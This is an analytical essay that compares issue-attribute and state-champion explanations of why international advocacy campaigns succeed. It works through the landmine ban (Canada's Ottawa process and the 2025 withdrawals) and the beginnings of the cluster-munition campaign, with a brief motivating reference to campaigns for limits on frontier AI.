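# State champions and political opportunity as rival explanations of advocacy success

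## Two explanations of why some international campaigns succeed

International advocacy campaigns are organised attempts by private groups in several countries to change what governments do. Since 1992 such groups have asked governments to outlaw or restrict antipersonnel landmines, cluster bombs, blinding lasers, small arms, depleted uranium ammunition, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. A few campaigns won a treaty within several years. Others have gone on for a decade or longer without one, though the harms they address look just as grave. Citizens' groups now also ask for limits on frontier AI, meaning rules that forbid or halt some development or use of the most capable general-purpose AI models. These groups have a practical reason to ask why campaigns succeed.

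Political scientists have mostly explained why some international campaigns succeed in two ways. In the first, success depends on the harm itself, and campaigns win when innocent people suffer bodily injury and everyone can see who caused it. In the second, success depends on the setting, and campaigns win when a government takes up the cause and negotiates it in a favourable place at a favourable time. Few scholars hold either view in pure form, but the two lead to different advice. A campaigner who accepts the first explanation will spend money on photographs and victims' testimony, while one who accepts the second will spend it on seeking a foreign ministry's support.

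In *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, Price (2003) reviewed seven books on activism across borders. He found that scholars had described many of the things activists do but had only begun to explain why some activists fail. He saw some merit in the complaint that scholars rarely study failures. Studying only successful campaigns cannot show whether a feature they share helped them succeed, because failed campaigns may have had it too.

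### Features of the harm

The issue-attribute theory comes from *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), by the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink. The book studies advocacy networks, in which organisations and individuals in several countries campaign together for a cause because of shared values. These networks campaigned most often on two kinds of issue. The first was bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially where a short and clear causal chain links the culprit to the victim. The second was the denial of legal equality of opportunity, as under apartheid.

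Each attribute helps a campaign in a different way. A campaign in thirty countries cannot count on shared views about property or religion, but it can count on a common horror of bodily injury. Price quotes Keck and Sikkink, who write that such issues "transcend a specific cultural or political context". A government can say that a wounded soldier accepted the risk, but it cannot say so of an innocent victim such as a farmer's child. A short causal chain gives campaigners somebody to blame and something to demand. Keck and Sikkink separated harm that identifiable people do on purpose from harm that arises out of the structure of a society. Campaigners can demand that a torturer stop, but with rural poverty they have nobody to direct the demand to. A short chain also makes for a short message, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, list the simple one-line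 message among the features that scholars expect activists to look for. Legal equality works differently, since the injustice is written into a law and the remedy is to change the wording, but it plays little part in arms control.

Keck and Sikkink never claimed that these attributes are enough. They also looked at the activists, especially how dense their network is, and at the target, especially how vulnerable it is to pressure. Their best-known idea, the "boomerang", concerns the political setting. A group that its own government shuts out takes its case to allies abroad, who then press that government from outside. But they argued against explanations based on political structure alone, because some movements had done much better than others within the same political setting. Sikkink (2005) returned to this point seven years later in *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the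 Insider-Outsider Coalition*.

### Sponsor, forum and opening

The rival account has three parts, which come from rather different literatures. The most visible is the state champion, or sponsor: a government that adopts a campaign's demand, convenes negotiations on it, recruits other states and accepts diplomatic disadvantages to bring about an agreement. Private groups need a champion because they cannot call a diplomatic conference or vote in one. According to Price, the influence activists draw from their expertise is often greatest before negotiations begin. He cites Ann Marie Clark's study of Amnesty International, in which campaigners lost their place in the formal process as talks entered the crucial phases. From then on, a participant with a seat in the negotiations has to press the campaign's demand.

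The state that champions a campaign has often been a middle power, which has diplomatic weight but lacks the military or economic strength of a great power. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen link the landmine campaign to Canada and the cluster-munition campaign to Norway, and they name the United Kingdom as the backer of the campaign on arms transfers. A champion seldom works alone. It shares the work with a core group, the small set of governments that help it plan and steer a negotiation. Price judged the coalitions of like-minded countries behind the landmine treaty and the statute of the International Criminal Court to be crucial, and he found it striking that a number of campaigns had some success without the great powers. Bob (2009), in *New human rights issues understanding their contentious rise*, also describes the part that states played in both treaties as extensive and not confined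 to the final vote.

Forum choice is the decision about where to negotiate, which also determines who takes part and whether one state can block the result. Under a consensus rule, a body adopts nothing if any participating state objects. States meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty on inhumane weapons, decide by consensus. Willing states can avoid this rule through a stand-alone process, a treaty negotiation set up outside existing United Nations bodies. The states that would have objected will probably stay away, however, and they may be the ones with the largest stocks of the weapon.

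Sikkink treats a forum's openness as something an observer can look up. Bodies connected to the UN's Economic and Social Council grant non-governmental organisations consultative status, and many let some of them speak and submit documents for the record. The World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund had no such provisions when she wrote. She expects openness to vary by period, region and subject. International institutions were more open in the 1990s than in the 1960s, and human rights institutions are more open than trade institutions. She then distinguishes four combinations of domestic and international openness. Activists have poor chances when institutions are closed both at home and abroad. They use the boomerang pattern when institutions are closed at home but open abroad. When institutions are open at home but closed abroad, activists campaign defensively, as when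 environmental groups try to keep trade bodies from overturning domestic laws. When both are open, insiders and outsiders can form a coalition.

For arms control, this notion of openness leaves out the decision rule. A conference can give campaigners badges, speaking time and a place for their papers and still let one delegation block the text, so a campaign may have plenty of access and still fail.

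The broadest part of the account is the political opportunity structure, meaning the features of a political setting, such as access, allies, divided elites and timing, that help or hinder a campaign. The idea comes from the study of domestic protest. Sidney Tarrow argued in *Power in Movement* (1994) that people with mild grievances may mobilise when opportunities open, while people with deep grievances but no opportunity may stay quiet. Doug McAdam proposed a short list of dimensions: how open the political system is, how stable elite alignments are, whether the movement has elite allies, and how able and inclined the state is to repress. Goodwin and Jasper set out this list in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine* (1999) before attacking it. Jutta Joachim applied the idea to the United Nations in *Framing Issues and Seizing Opportunities* (2003), a study of the campaigns on violence against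 women and on reproductive rights. She attributed what women's groups achieved there to access, influential allies and shifts in political alignments, as well as to the groups' own organisation and skill in presenting the problem.

A wide political opening can later close. According to several of the case studies that Price reviewed, left-of-centre governments had come to power across the Western democracies in the 1990s, the decade of the landmine treaty, the court's statute and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Price asked whether those years were an anomaly and whether a different set of governments could reverse the gains. Two decades later, *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) reports that 130 countries have restricted non-governmental organisations' access to foreign funding. It also describes conservative networks that copy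 the methods of progressive ones, including CitizenGo, which has 18 million members.

### What counts as success

"Success" can mean that an issue reaches the international agenda, that states conclude a treaty, or that behaviour changes. Writers on advocacy shift between these meanings, which causes much of their apparent disagreement.

Bob gives one of the clearer accounts of the stages a campaign goes through. A group first has to present its grievance as a claim of right. It then has to persuade "gatekeepers", the few large organisations such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch whose adoption of a cause makes others take notice. States then accept or reject the new norm, and if they accept it, someone has to put it into practice domestically. Bob warns that real cases are messier. For example, he observes that some rights already in international conventions attract hardly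 any money or attention.

He also shows that scale alone does not get a problem onto the agenda. The major human rights organisations long neglected the Dalits, or Untouchables, who number some 160 million in India and another 90 million elsewhere. This counts less against Keck and Sikkink than it may seem to, because their theory never made the number of victims decisive, and a whole social order inflicts caste discrimination, with no short causal chain leading back to one responsible party.

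Price reviews Susan Burgerman's study of human rights campaigns in El Salvador and Guatemala. She concluded that a state violating human rights changes its behaviour only if some part of its elite can control the armed forces and cares what the outside world thinks. A treaty without the great powers may not change how the largest armies behave. Price asked whether the landmine and court agreements might be hollow victories, but left the question open.

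The two explanations need not compete at every stage. Bodily harm could explain which issues get a hearing, while a state champion could explain which hearings end in a treaty. Any test therefore has to name the stage it concerns. For the arms cases, the treaty is the most useful stage because it has a date and a text, and because the two explanations differ most there.

### What each explanation predicts

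The cleanest comparison varies one factor and holds the other constant. A weapon causes the same injuries before and after a new government adopts the cause, and whether states negotiate in Geneva or at a conference that a government hosts elsewhere. If the harm decides whether a campaign succeeds, these changes should make little difference. The reverse comparison looks at weapons with different effects on the body within one forum and period.

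| What changes | Result if attributes decide | Result if the setting decides |
|---|---|---|
| The harm stays the same; a champion appears or the talks move to another forum | Much the same as before | A stalled campaign gets its treaty, or a promising one loses it |
| The setting stays the same; the harm differs from weapon to weapon | Campaigns about plain injury to innocent people win and the rest fail | Campaigns fare alike, whatever the injury |

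Real cases will rarely be this clear, mainly because governments choose their causes. A foreign minister who wants a success may pick an issue with maimed children and an obvious culprit because it looks winnable. The issue's attributes would then lead to success by attracting a champion, and even a perfect match between champions and treaties would not be evidence against Keck and Sikkink. Harms with all the right attributes but no champion help to separate the two explanations, as do harms with poor attributes that found one. Charli Carpenter's research on neglected issues is useful for the same reason, since it starts from causes that campaigners passed over.

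It could also be that neither theory explains success alone but a combination of the two does. Perhaps a treaty needs both a vivid harm and a willing state. In that case, changing the setting would help only some of the campaigns that would otherwise fail, and the interesting result would be which ones it helped.

### An objection that applies to both

Critics of the attribute theory reply that activists partly make the attributes. Bob assumes that describing a grievance as a rights violation is a political project and that there is "nothing 'natural' about it". Price cites an example from Clark's book: "disappearances", the secret abduction of people by their own governments, had no name until Amnesty International supplied one. An effective campaign makes the victims look innocent and the culprits look guilty. A scholar who studies the campaign after it has succeeded will find every attribute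 in place, and could mistake some of the campaign's effects for causes of its success.

In *What explains advocacy success in setting global agendas?*, Gneiting (2016) distinguishes the features of an issue that advocates can hardly alter, such as how many people a condition affects and what scientists know about it, from those that people ascribe to it, such as who bears the moral responsibility. Tobacco control, unlike alcohol control, produced a global treaty. Tobacco use leads more directly to disease than alcohol use does, and it has no healthy level. Campaigners did not create these facts, but they still had to persuade the public that smoking was a matter of public health and that the individual smoker was not simply to blame. Gneiting adds that a tobacco treaty had seemed highly unrealistic only a few years before states adopted one.

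Keck and Sikkink recognized this themselves, and admired networks for their skill at finding a deliberate culprit for part of a structural problem. An analyst should therefore judge the attributes by what was known of the harm when the campaign began, not by how the campaign's posters later described it. This is easier for weapons than for most subjects because surgeons can describe a wound without taking sides. It is hard for frontier AI, at least where the feared harm has not happened yet.

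Goodwin and Jasper made a similar criticism of political opportunity theory. They argued that if a political opportunity is anything that affects people's chance to act together, the claim that movements need opportunities is a tautology, while a narrower definition gives the claim content but fails to explain particular movements. As evidence of the narrower definition's failure, they noted that other contributors to the volume in which McAdam proposed his four dimensions had to add the legitimacy of the state, the international environment, informal procedures and the capacity to carry out policy. A study of the American movement for peace in Central America counted President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, even though it was also the movement's grievance. Tarrow had already complained in 1996 that analyses that specify opportunity after the event come close to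 mere description.

Goodwin and Jasper were writing about why movements arise, not why states sign treaties, but the same danger applies to explaining treaties. An analyst who knows that a treaty passed can always find some election, scandal or war that made the moment favorable, and would have called the same moment unfavorable if the talks had collapsed.

Empirical findings also supported the critics. The sociologist Ruud Koopmans noted in 2005 that even among studies that find effects of opportunity, the same variable, such as repression or a left-wing government, helps movements in some and hurts them in others. Caraway (2006), in *Political openness and transnational activism*, found the same inconsistency in research on cross-border campaigns. Some scholars held that closed political systems promote such campaigns because blocked activists look abroad, while others held that they prevent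 them because repression leaves no local partners. Her comparison of labour activism aimed at Burma, Indonesia and India suggests that each view is right about a different kind of activism. A campaign that needs constant contact with local groups cannot run in a place like Burma under military rule, but a complaint to the International Labour Organization can still go ahead.

Tarrow replied to Goodwin and Jasper in *Regress and Progress in the Study of Contentious Politics* (1999), accusing them of attacking a caricature and of waging a war between paradigms when the field needed a synthesis. His complaint about tone is fair, but it doesn't answer their logical objection. Later replies did better. Meyer and Minkoff (2004) asked scholars to distinguish a political system's general openness from its openness to a particular constituency, to distinguish formal openings from perceived ones, and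 to test the effects on different outcomes separately. Koopmans thought that using the concept of political opportunity more precisely could partly fix the problem. Sikkink similarly answers the old puzzle about unequal movements in one country by arguing that openness varies by issue. A democracy that has passed an amnesty law is closed to people who want trials for past abuses but may be wide open to everyone else.

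These replies to the charge of circularity work to the extent that the analyst writes down the opening before looking at the result. A consensus rule easily meets this condition because it is part of a body's written procedures. A change of government also meets it, but "the time was ripe" does not. Of the three parts of the setting account, the forum's decision rule is therefore the least open to the charge, and opportunity in the loose sense is the most open.

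### A framework that uses both

Global health researchers no longer choose between the two explanations. A group around the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman, including Gneiting, compared pairs of problems that were similar in type and level of harm but received different amounts of attention: tobacco and alcohol, maternal and newborn deaths, and tuberculosis and pneumonia. The group identified ten factors. Four concern the network and its actors (leadership, governance, composition and framing strategies), three concern the policy environment (allies and opponents, funding, and norms), and three concern the issue itself (its severity, its tractability and the groups it affects).

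Keck and Sikkink's attributes fall mostly under the last heading, and the setting account falls mostly under the policy environment. Gneiting concludes that good advocates both choose easy issues and make issues easy. He calls this answer unsatisfying, and it is, because with ten factors and a handful of paired cases, some combination can explain nearly any outcome. The framework works best as a checklist of factors to consider. It does not weight them, and it does not distinguish a champion from any other ally, perhaps because the World Health Organization already existed to host the tobacco talks. The pairing of cases is the part most worth borrowing.

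The framework also considers the quality of the campaigners, which neither rival explanation stresses. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen studied six disarmament campaigns and found much the same organisations in one after another, with a small set of professionals who moved between employers and stayed at the centre of the network. They think this explains which weapons become targets, and when, better than the features of the weapons do. The campaign against "killer robots", for example, which began in 2013, had no victims yet, no simple message and no state sponsor. The overlap also makes arms-control treaties easier to compare, because if similar people used similar methods each time, differences in skill are less likely to explain the differences in result.

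### A working test of a state champion

"Sponsor" and "champion" are as easy to apply after the event as "opportunity" is. Any successful treaty has some government that worked hard for it, and that government will usually claim the credit. The following test is this report's own, and none of the works above supplies it. A government champions a rule if it does five things:

1. It demands a specific rule, one that names what states or companies must stop doing. A call for responsible behaviour or for more discussion falls short.
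2. It convenes talks with a deadline and a text. A summit that ends in a declaration of shared concern falls short.
3. It recruits a core group of other governments that help to draft, lobby and pay.
4. It accepts cost, such as a quarrel with an ally or the loss of a weapon or a business of its own.
5. It goes on without the great powers if it must.

Diplomatic documents can settle the first three parts of the test. Cost is harder to judge because governments exaggerate it when they want praise and hide it when voters might object. If the great powers join willingly, it is impossible to observe whether the champion would have gone on without them. The best substitute is a public commitment to continue, made before their answer was known. Voting for a resolution, paying for research or speaking warmly at a campaign's events does not make a government a champion, though all of these may help.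 Because governments can share the role or one can take over from another, the test applies to a government over a stated period, and a government can meet some parts but not others.

A government can do all five and still fail, so the test does not simply restate success. Too few states may attend, or those that do may weaken the text until it forbids nothing that anyone does. The distinction is less clear for the second of the five. A state that has gathered delegations around a draft with a closing date has already done much of the work of producing a treaty, so saying that it caused the treaty is close to saying that negotiations cause agreements. It is more informative to ask why that government chose to begin when it did, despite the sacrifices involved, when others with the same evidence of harm did not.

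## Landmines: Canada sets a deadline outside the United Nations

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive that a person sets off by stepping on it or catching a tripwire. Armies traditionally laid mines to protect fixed positions and to steer an enemy into their fire, so most of the casualties were soldiers. From the Vietnam War onwards, poorly trained forces spread mines among civilians, often to empty farmland or keep refugees from returning, and seldom mapped them. A mine can stay live for decades. Landmines had nearly all the features that help a campaign succeed according to the attribute theory, including torn limbs and victims who were farmers and children.

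In 1980 states agreed to mild restrictions on landmines in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but fifteen years later only 52 had ratified the convention. *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford, 2000) points out that Soviet forces mined Afghanistan heavily in the 1980s and that the warring parties in Cambodia did the same, with little international reaction. In 1994 every state still treated landmines as legal.

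### The campaign and the Geneva amendment

Six organisations from France, Germany, Britain and the United States launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. They included groups that treated the wounded, cleared mines or documented breaches of the laws of war. In *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999), Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign, describes a coalition with no secretariat or central office, in which each member chose its own work. By the time she wrote, the campaign had more than 1,200 member organisations in 80 countries.

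The first results came from single governments. The United States Senate voted in 1992 to stop American exports of mines, at the urging of Senator Patrick Leahy, and Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995. A multilateral conference to review the CCW ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with an amended protocol on mines that fell far short of a ban, although more than 40 states already wanted one. Russia, India, China and the United States all said they still needed mines, and under the consensus rule any one of them could block a ban. The protocol's definition was also weak because it covered mines "primarily" designed for a person to set off, and the Red Cross feared that a government would claim some other primary purpose for its mines.

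During the Geneva talks, the campaign had asked sympathetic governments to identify themselves as a bloc. These governments met three times that spring. At the last meeting, on the closing day of the review conference, Canada offered to host a conference in the autumn.

### How Canada came to set a date

Canada had been an unlikely candidate, since in 1995 its defence ministry opposed a ban even as a distant goal. *The Ottawa Process* (Collins 1998) draws on the political scientist Brian Tomlin to describe the debate inside the government. Foreign Minister André Ouellet thought it futile to pay for clearing mines while other people were laying new ones. He proposed destroying Canada's stockpile, but Defence Minister David Collenette refused. Because of a clerical error, the UN Secretary-General had listed Canada among the states with a moratorium on exports, and Ouellet urged Collenette to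 make the listing true. Collenette's officials warned him that this would lead to further concessions, but he eventually agreed to the moratorium and nothing else.

Ouellet also announced, as his "personal view", that mines should be banned everywhere. Robert Lawson, a desk officer in the foreign ministry, faxed the transcript to Mines Action Canada, the national coalition of campaign groups, and its members flooded the minister's office with congratulations on Canada's new policy, although Canada had not yet adopted one. By January 1996 the foreign ministry had won enough of the argument for the government to announce a moratorium on producing, transferring and using mines. Lloyd Axworthy replaced Ouellet the same month.

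The conference that Canada had promised met in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, with 50 states as full participants and 24 as observers. The participants produced a declaration calling for a treaty at the earliest possible date. The United States supported it but would not agree to a formal deadline, according to the Wilson Center's summary of a talk by Christopher Kirkey on Canadian-American relations. Axworthy set a deadline himself in his speech at the closing session, when he invited every government to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a ban.

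Campaigners gave him a standing ovation, and the president of the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General endorsed the idea at once. Many diplomats were angry because they had just spent three days agreeing on something milder. Williams recalls that even the governments that truly wanted a ban "were horrified by the challenge". Most campaigners had not expected it either. Maxwell Cameron, another scholar Collins quotes, counts it as one of the few times a government official was ahead of the campaigners.

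The plan could easily have failed. Maslen and Herby (1998), who were in the Red Cross delegation at the later negotiations, report in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that only about fifty governments had publicly declared support for a total ban. Most observers thought the Geneva protocol was the strictest rule that states would accept. All five permanent members of the Security Council opposed negotiating a ban this way. If few states had come back to sign, Canada would have embarrassed itself and given opponents of a ban proof that states would accept nothing stricter than the Geneva protocol. Even if the plan succeeded, a treaty without the United States would divide Canada from its closest ally and complicate joint operations within NATO. At home, the analysts Fen Hampson and Dean Oliver accused Axworthy of "pulpit rhetoric" and of neglecting the ordinary tools of diplomacy.

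A ban required less military sacrifice. Rutherford thinks that most states that signed gave up nothing they needed for their defence, and this was probably true of Canada. Collins remarks that governments pick their campaigns, and that Canada's government chose this one partly for glory and partly for practicality. Ouellet had read the opinion polls and the heavy mail to his office as clear support for a ban. The nature of landmine injuries therefore helped to make Canada a champion of the ban.

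### What the campaign could not have supplied

Negotiating the treaty took fourteen months. The figures below are mostly from Maslen and Herby. The number of governments that adopted the text in Oslo and the final count of signatures come from a speech that Human Rights Watch published. Maslen and Herby put the final count at 121.

| Meeting | Governments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa, October 1996 | 50 participants, 24 observers | Declaration; Axworthy's deadline |
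| Vienna, February 1997 | 111 | Comments on Austria's first draft |
| Bonn, April 1997 | 121 | Debate on verification, no agreement |
| Brussels, June 1997 | 156 | 97 sign a declaration endorsing a total ban |
| Oslo, September 1997 | 89 adopt the text | Final treaty |
| Ottawa, December 1997 | 122 sign | Treaty open for ratification |

The deadline was Canada's most important contribution. Foreign ministries could ignore a date set by campaigners, but when a host government set one, the states that had just called for the earliest possible treaty had to accept it or explain what they had meant by that call. Canada also provided a place to sign the treaty and sent official invitations that ministers had to answer.

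Austria circulated a first draft within weeks and revised it after each round of comments. From then on governments argued about a specific text, which the drafters could adjust to meet their objections. The first draft gave states one year to destroy their stockpiles and five to clear mined ground. The final treaty allows four and ten, and heavily mined countries can ask for extensions. The second draft dropped the word "primarily" from the definition after the Red Cross and the campaign objected to it.

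Any government could come to Brussels and sign the declaration, which accepted a total ban in principle, but only signatories could vote in Oslo. The others could attend as observers, alongside the Red Cross and the campaign. Norway, which convened the Oslo conference, also announced rules that let a two-thirds majority settle any point on which governments could not reach consensus. Such a rule affects bargaining even when nobody calls a vote, because a government that cannot block a text has to persuade others to change it.

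"Canada" is partly shorthand here for a core group of ten states, which the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention* lists as Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Austria drafted the treaty, Belgium and Norway hosted meetings, and a South African ambassador, Jakob Selebi, chaired the final negotiation. Several large powers wanted to move the subject to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, which also works by consensus and so gives each member a veto. In 1997 Mexico blocked the proposal to put landmines on its agenda. A conference without a veto wrote a treaty that same year, but comparing the two isn't quite fair, because Mexico belonged to the group running the treaty negotiation.

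### Oslo and the American exceptions

The Oslo conference opened on 1 September 1997, the day after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had visited minefields in Angola and Bosnia that year. The United States joined late and made five linked demands. It wanted an exception for Korea, a later date for the treaty to take effect, a definition that excluded antipersonnel mines packed with antitank mines, stricter verification, and a right to withdraw in a national emergency. The other delegations refused the Korean exception and the change to the definition, the two demands that mattered most to Washington.

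Canada was less firm than its reputation suggests. In the summer Axworthy told the magazine *Maclean's* that there might be room for "some exceptionality" over Korea, and in September he spoke of transitional measures. In the last hours at Oslo, Canada supported giving the Americans more time. Valerie Warmington, the chair of Mines Action Canada and a member of the Canadian delegation, told her colleagues in Ottawa, who issued a press release reporting that Canada was accused of selling out the treaty to American policy. The conference considered a transition period for any state that wanted one, but the United States found it insufficient and the idea lapsed. Delegates formally adopted the text on 18 September.

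Canada met four parts of the five-part test of a state champion: it demanded a specific rule, convened talks with a deadline, helped to recruit a core group and accepted a quarrel with its main ally. It is doubtful whether it met the fifth, going on without the great powers. Canada began the process against their wishes, but at the end it looked for a way to bring one of them in, and the other delegations and its own campaigners resisted. The voting rule probably mattered more than Canada's resolve. Under a consensus rule in Oslo, the United States could have kept the Korean exception under negotiation by refusing to drop it.

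The treaty forbids states to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, and it allows no reservations. Its provisions for checking compliance are modest. Rutherford reports that campaigners accepted this because they wanted as many signatures as possible and expected intrusive inspections to deter governments from signing.

### The Nobel Peace Prize

Three weeks after the Oslo conference, the Nobel Committee announced that it would give the Peace Prize to the campaign and to Williams. Campaigners who had been meeting third secretaries in embassies now met ministers and even heads of state. The Human Rights Watch speech measures the prize's effect by the number of governments that signed the treaty. Before the announcement, most campaigners hoped only for signatures from the 89 that had adopted the text, but 122 governments signed in December.

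The comparison overstates the prize's effect. In June, 97 governments had already endorsed the goal of signing by the end of the year, so 89 is too low a starting point. More than 150 had voted at the United Nations in December 1996 for a resolution urging a treaty. News of Diana's death had also kept mines in the papers, and undecided governments tend to join as a fixed signing date approaches. The prize may well have persuaded some of the last 25 or so governments to sign, but it did not affect the treaty's text, which was already closed.

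### Campaigners or ministers

Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, treats the landmine campaign as a hard case for the idea that private groups can change what states want, because it concerned weapons and national security. He argues that campaigners taught governments to see their own interests differently, partly by "grafting", which means attaching a new rule to ones people already accept. Campaigners argued that mines broke the existing laws of war, since a soldier or a child can set one off and the harm to civilians is greater than the military use can justify.

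Rutherford says the campaign first drew attention to mines, and then got people to see them as a humanitarian problem, which gave doctors and aid workers as much standing in the debate as generals. The campaign did much of this through victims' stories and startling figures, many of them wrong. An early estimate put 35 million mines in Afghanistan. Even the later figure of 10 million would have required Soviet forces to lay about 3,000 a day for nine years. Hardly anyone checked such numbers until late 1997. The campaign and its allies also recruited soldiers. In April 1996, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, called for a ban in a full-page letter in the *New York Times*.

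Rutherford makes a good case on how mines reached the agenda. A Canadian official told him that the end of the Cold War had left arms-control negotiators with little to do, but this doesn't explain why they took up mines before child soldiers. Rutherford is more cautious about the treaty itself and concedes that any claim that states signed because of the campaign's agenda-setting is "hypothetical". He was also close to the campaign, having testified at Leahy's Senate hearing on landmines in 1994.

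Accounts of Canadian policy-making pick up at the point where his evidence becomes thin. In May 1996 the campaign already had photographs, figures and the support of generals, but it won only a weak protocol. Sixteen months later, much the same campaign against the same weapon won a ban. In between, Canada set a deadline and the negotiations moved outside the United Nations. Some governments also changed, which an observer could have noted at the time. Tony Blair's Labour Party won the British election of 1997 with a promise to ban mines, and Britain stopped siding with the United States on the issue. Rutherford gives Diana and the British charities much of the credit for this. But Labour made its promise before it took office, so better evidence of their influence is that Blair's government first kept a right to use mines in exceptional circumstances and gave it up only under further pressure.

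South Africa is harder to assign to either side. Its campaigners had fought apartheid alongside the people who took office in 1994, and the country announced its own ban in February 1997 under pressure from more than 100 local groups. Separating the political opening from the campaign there would be artificial.

The evidence suggests that campaigners deserve most of the credit for the demand for a ban, and Canada and its partners most of it for the speed and strength of the treaty. Axworthy told campaigners in October 1996 that they were "largely responsible for our being here today". But campaigners could not turn the Geneva protocol into a ban until a government was willing to negotiate elsewhere.

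### Did the treaty come "from below"?

Many diplomats and activists called the treaty a democratic breakthrough, a law that the world's citizens had made. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor who had directed the arms project at Human Rights Watch, one of the campaign's six founders, disagreed. In *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines*, Anderson (2000) doubts that an "international civil society" exists in any democratic sense. He sees the process as a gain for transnational elites at the expense of democracy, which he thinks can only be local. Beier similarly questions the "stock narrative" that the treaty began with activists and owed nothing to state initiative, and adds that talk of a global civil society can hide how little is heard from the most heavily mined places.

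The campaign's history gives them some support. All six founders came from rich Western countries, and most of the early work took place there. National campaigns were weak or absent in a number of countries, especially those under military rule. Public opinion is also a poor guide to which governments signed. In a 1996 Gallup survey of 21 countries, 83 per cent of Russians and 82 per cent of Indians wanted their governments to join a ban, but neither government did. Japan had the lowest support, at 58 per cent, but signed.

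These polls also weaken Anderson's case, since majorities in all 21 countries favoured the treaty and it is hard to see what democratic wish the elites overrode. He is stronger on accountability, because nobody had elected the campaigners and no voter could remove them. But that point concerns the treaty's legitimacy, and a small elite can cause a treaty as well as a mass movement can. On cause, his picture of officials and professional activists working closely together fits the record rather well, with Lawson's fax and Warmington's seat on the Canadian delegation as good examples.

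### Who stayed out, and who left

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign. Refusals were linked more to insecurity than to differences in how people viewed the injuries mines cause. By Rutherford's count, about 71 per cent of states in the Middle East and North Africa and 60 per cent in Asia and the Pacific had not signed by March 1999, compared with 6 per cent in the Americas.

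The treaty had some, but limited, effect on countries that stayed outside it. Russia and China suspended exports, and the number of countries producing mines fell from 54 to 16 by 1999. Eight of the twelve largest producers and exporters of the previous thirty years had signed. But the United States, which said in 1998 that it would work towards joining by 2006, had still not joined in 2020. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the Movement to Ban Land Mines* records that from December 2001 India and Pakistan mined their border in one of the largest such operations for many years.

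No member left the treaty for more than 25 years after it was signed. Then, within about a month in the spring of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland announced that they would leave (Axworthy and Arbour, 2025). All five border Russia. They gave formal notice that summer, and the withdrawals took effect in December 2025 for the Baltic states, January 2026 for Finland and February 2026 for Poland.

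The negotiators had argued about this possibility in 1997. Some delegations wanted no right of withdrawal at all, because governments would use it in wartime, when the ban mattered most. The compromise lets a state leave after six months' notice, but a state at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. A government that expects a war can still leave in advance, as these five did.

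Mines cause the same injuries as they did in 1997, so the attributes of the harm cannot explain why the five governments left the treaty. Their view of Russia had changed. The Ottawa process had succeeded partly by letting unwilling states, including Russia, stay away. Finland was a full participant at the first Ottawa conference but hesitated and joined the treaty only in 2012. It then observed the ban for fourteen years, although neighbouring Russia had never accepted it.

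## Cluster munitions: Norway starts a second negotiation

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or artillery shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bomblets over a wide area. It can injure civilians during an attack and for years afterwards, because some bomblets land without exploding and stay live. From 2007, governments discussed cluster munitions both in the CCW in Geneva and in a separate process that Norway started. The two processes dealt with the same weapon and involved many of the same delegates, but only Norway's produced a treaty. Few episodes in arms control come as close to a controlled comparison. *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (Borrie, 2012) calls two simultaneous global negotiations on one weapon "highly unusual".

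*Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009) is the fullest account of both negotiations and draws on more than 90 interviews. Borrie worked at the United Nations' disarmament research institute and sat in on the talks in both forums. Norway paid for the book, and in 2006 Borrie had told a meeting of diplomats and campaigners that they should be ready to leave Geneva. Borrie is frank about all this and about the campaign's quarrels, but the book is still an insider's account.

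### An old harm

American aircraft dropped huge numbers of cluster bombs on South-East Asia in the 1960s and early 1970s, and Laos is still the most heavily contaminated country. Sweden and other states proposed a ban in 1974, without success. When states concluded the CCW in 1980, they restricted incendiary weapons such as napalm but not cluster munitions. In *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, Rosert (2018) compares the two weapons and tries to explain this difference by how much attention each received. Both had maimed people in the same war, so a theory based on the injury does not easily explain why states treated them differently.

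By 2007 the charity Handicap International had confirmed 13,306 casualties of cluster munitions worldwide, almost 98 per cent of them civilians, and thought the true total was at least 55,000. Cluster munitions match landmines on the innocence of their victims, though they had hurt far fewer people. The causal chain is slightly less clear, because a bomblet that takes off a farmer's leg in peacetime has malfunctioned, while a mine that does so has worked as intended. Governments could therefore promise better fuses, and for years they did, distinguishing "good" reliable cluster munitions from "bad" old ones.

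### Geneva, 1999 to 2006

Human Rights Watch first called for a worldwide halt to the use of cluster munitions at a CCW meeting in December 1999, according to The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*. In November 2003 the CCW's members adopted a protocol on clearing explosives left behind by war, but it put no specific limit on cluster munitions. Campaigners founded the Cluster Munition Coalition the same month.

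The next attempt came at the CCW's review conference in November 2006. According to Borrie, six states proposed negotiating a binding instrument, while the European Union, whose members were divided, offered a text that asked only for recommendations. In the final week Britain, an EU member, undercut the EU text with one it had agreed with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The British text provided for one more meeting of experts to "consider further" how existing law applied to cluster munitions. The conference adopted it, and Mexico formally dissociated itself from the result.

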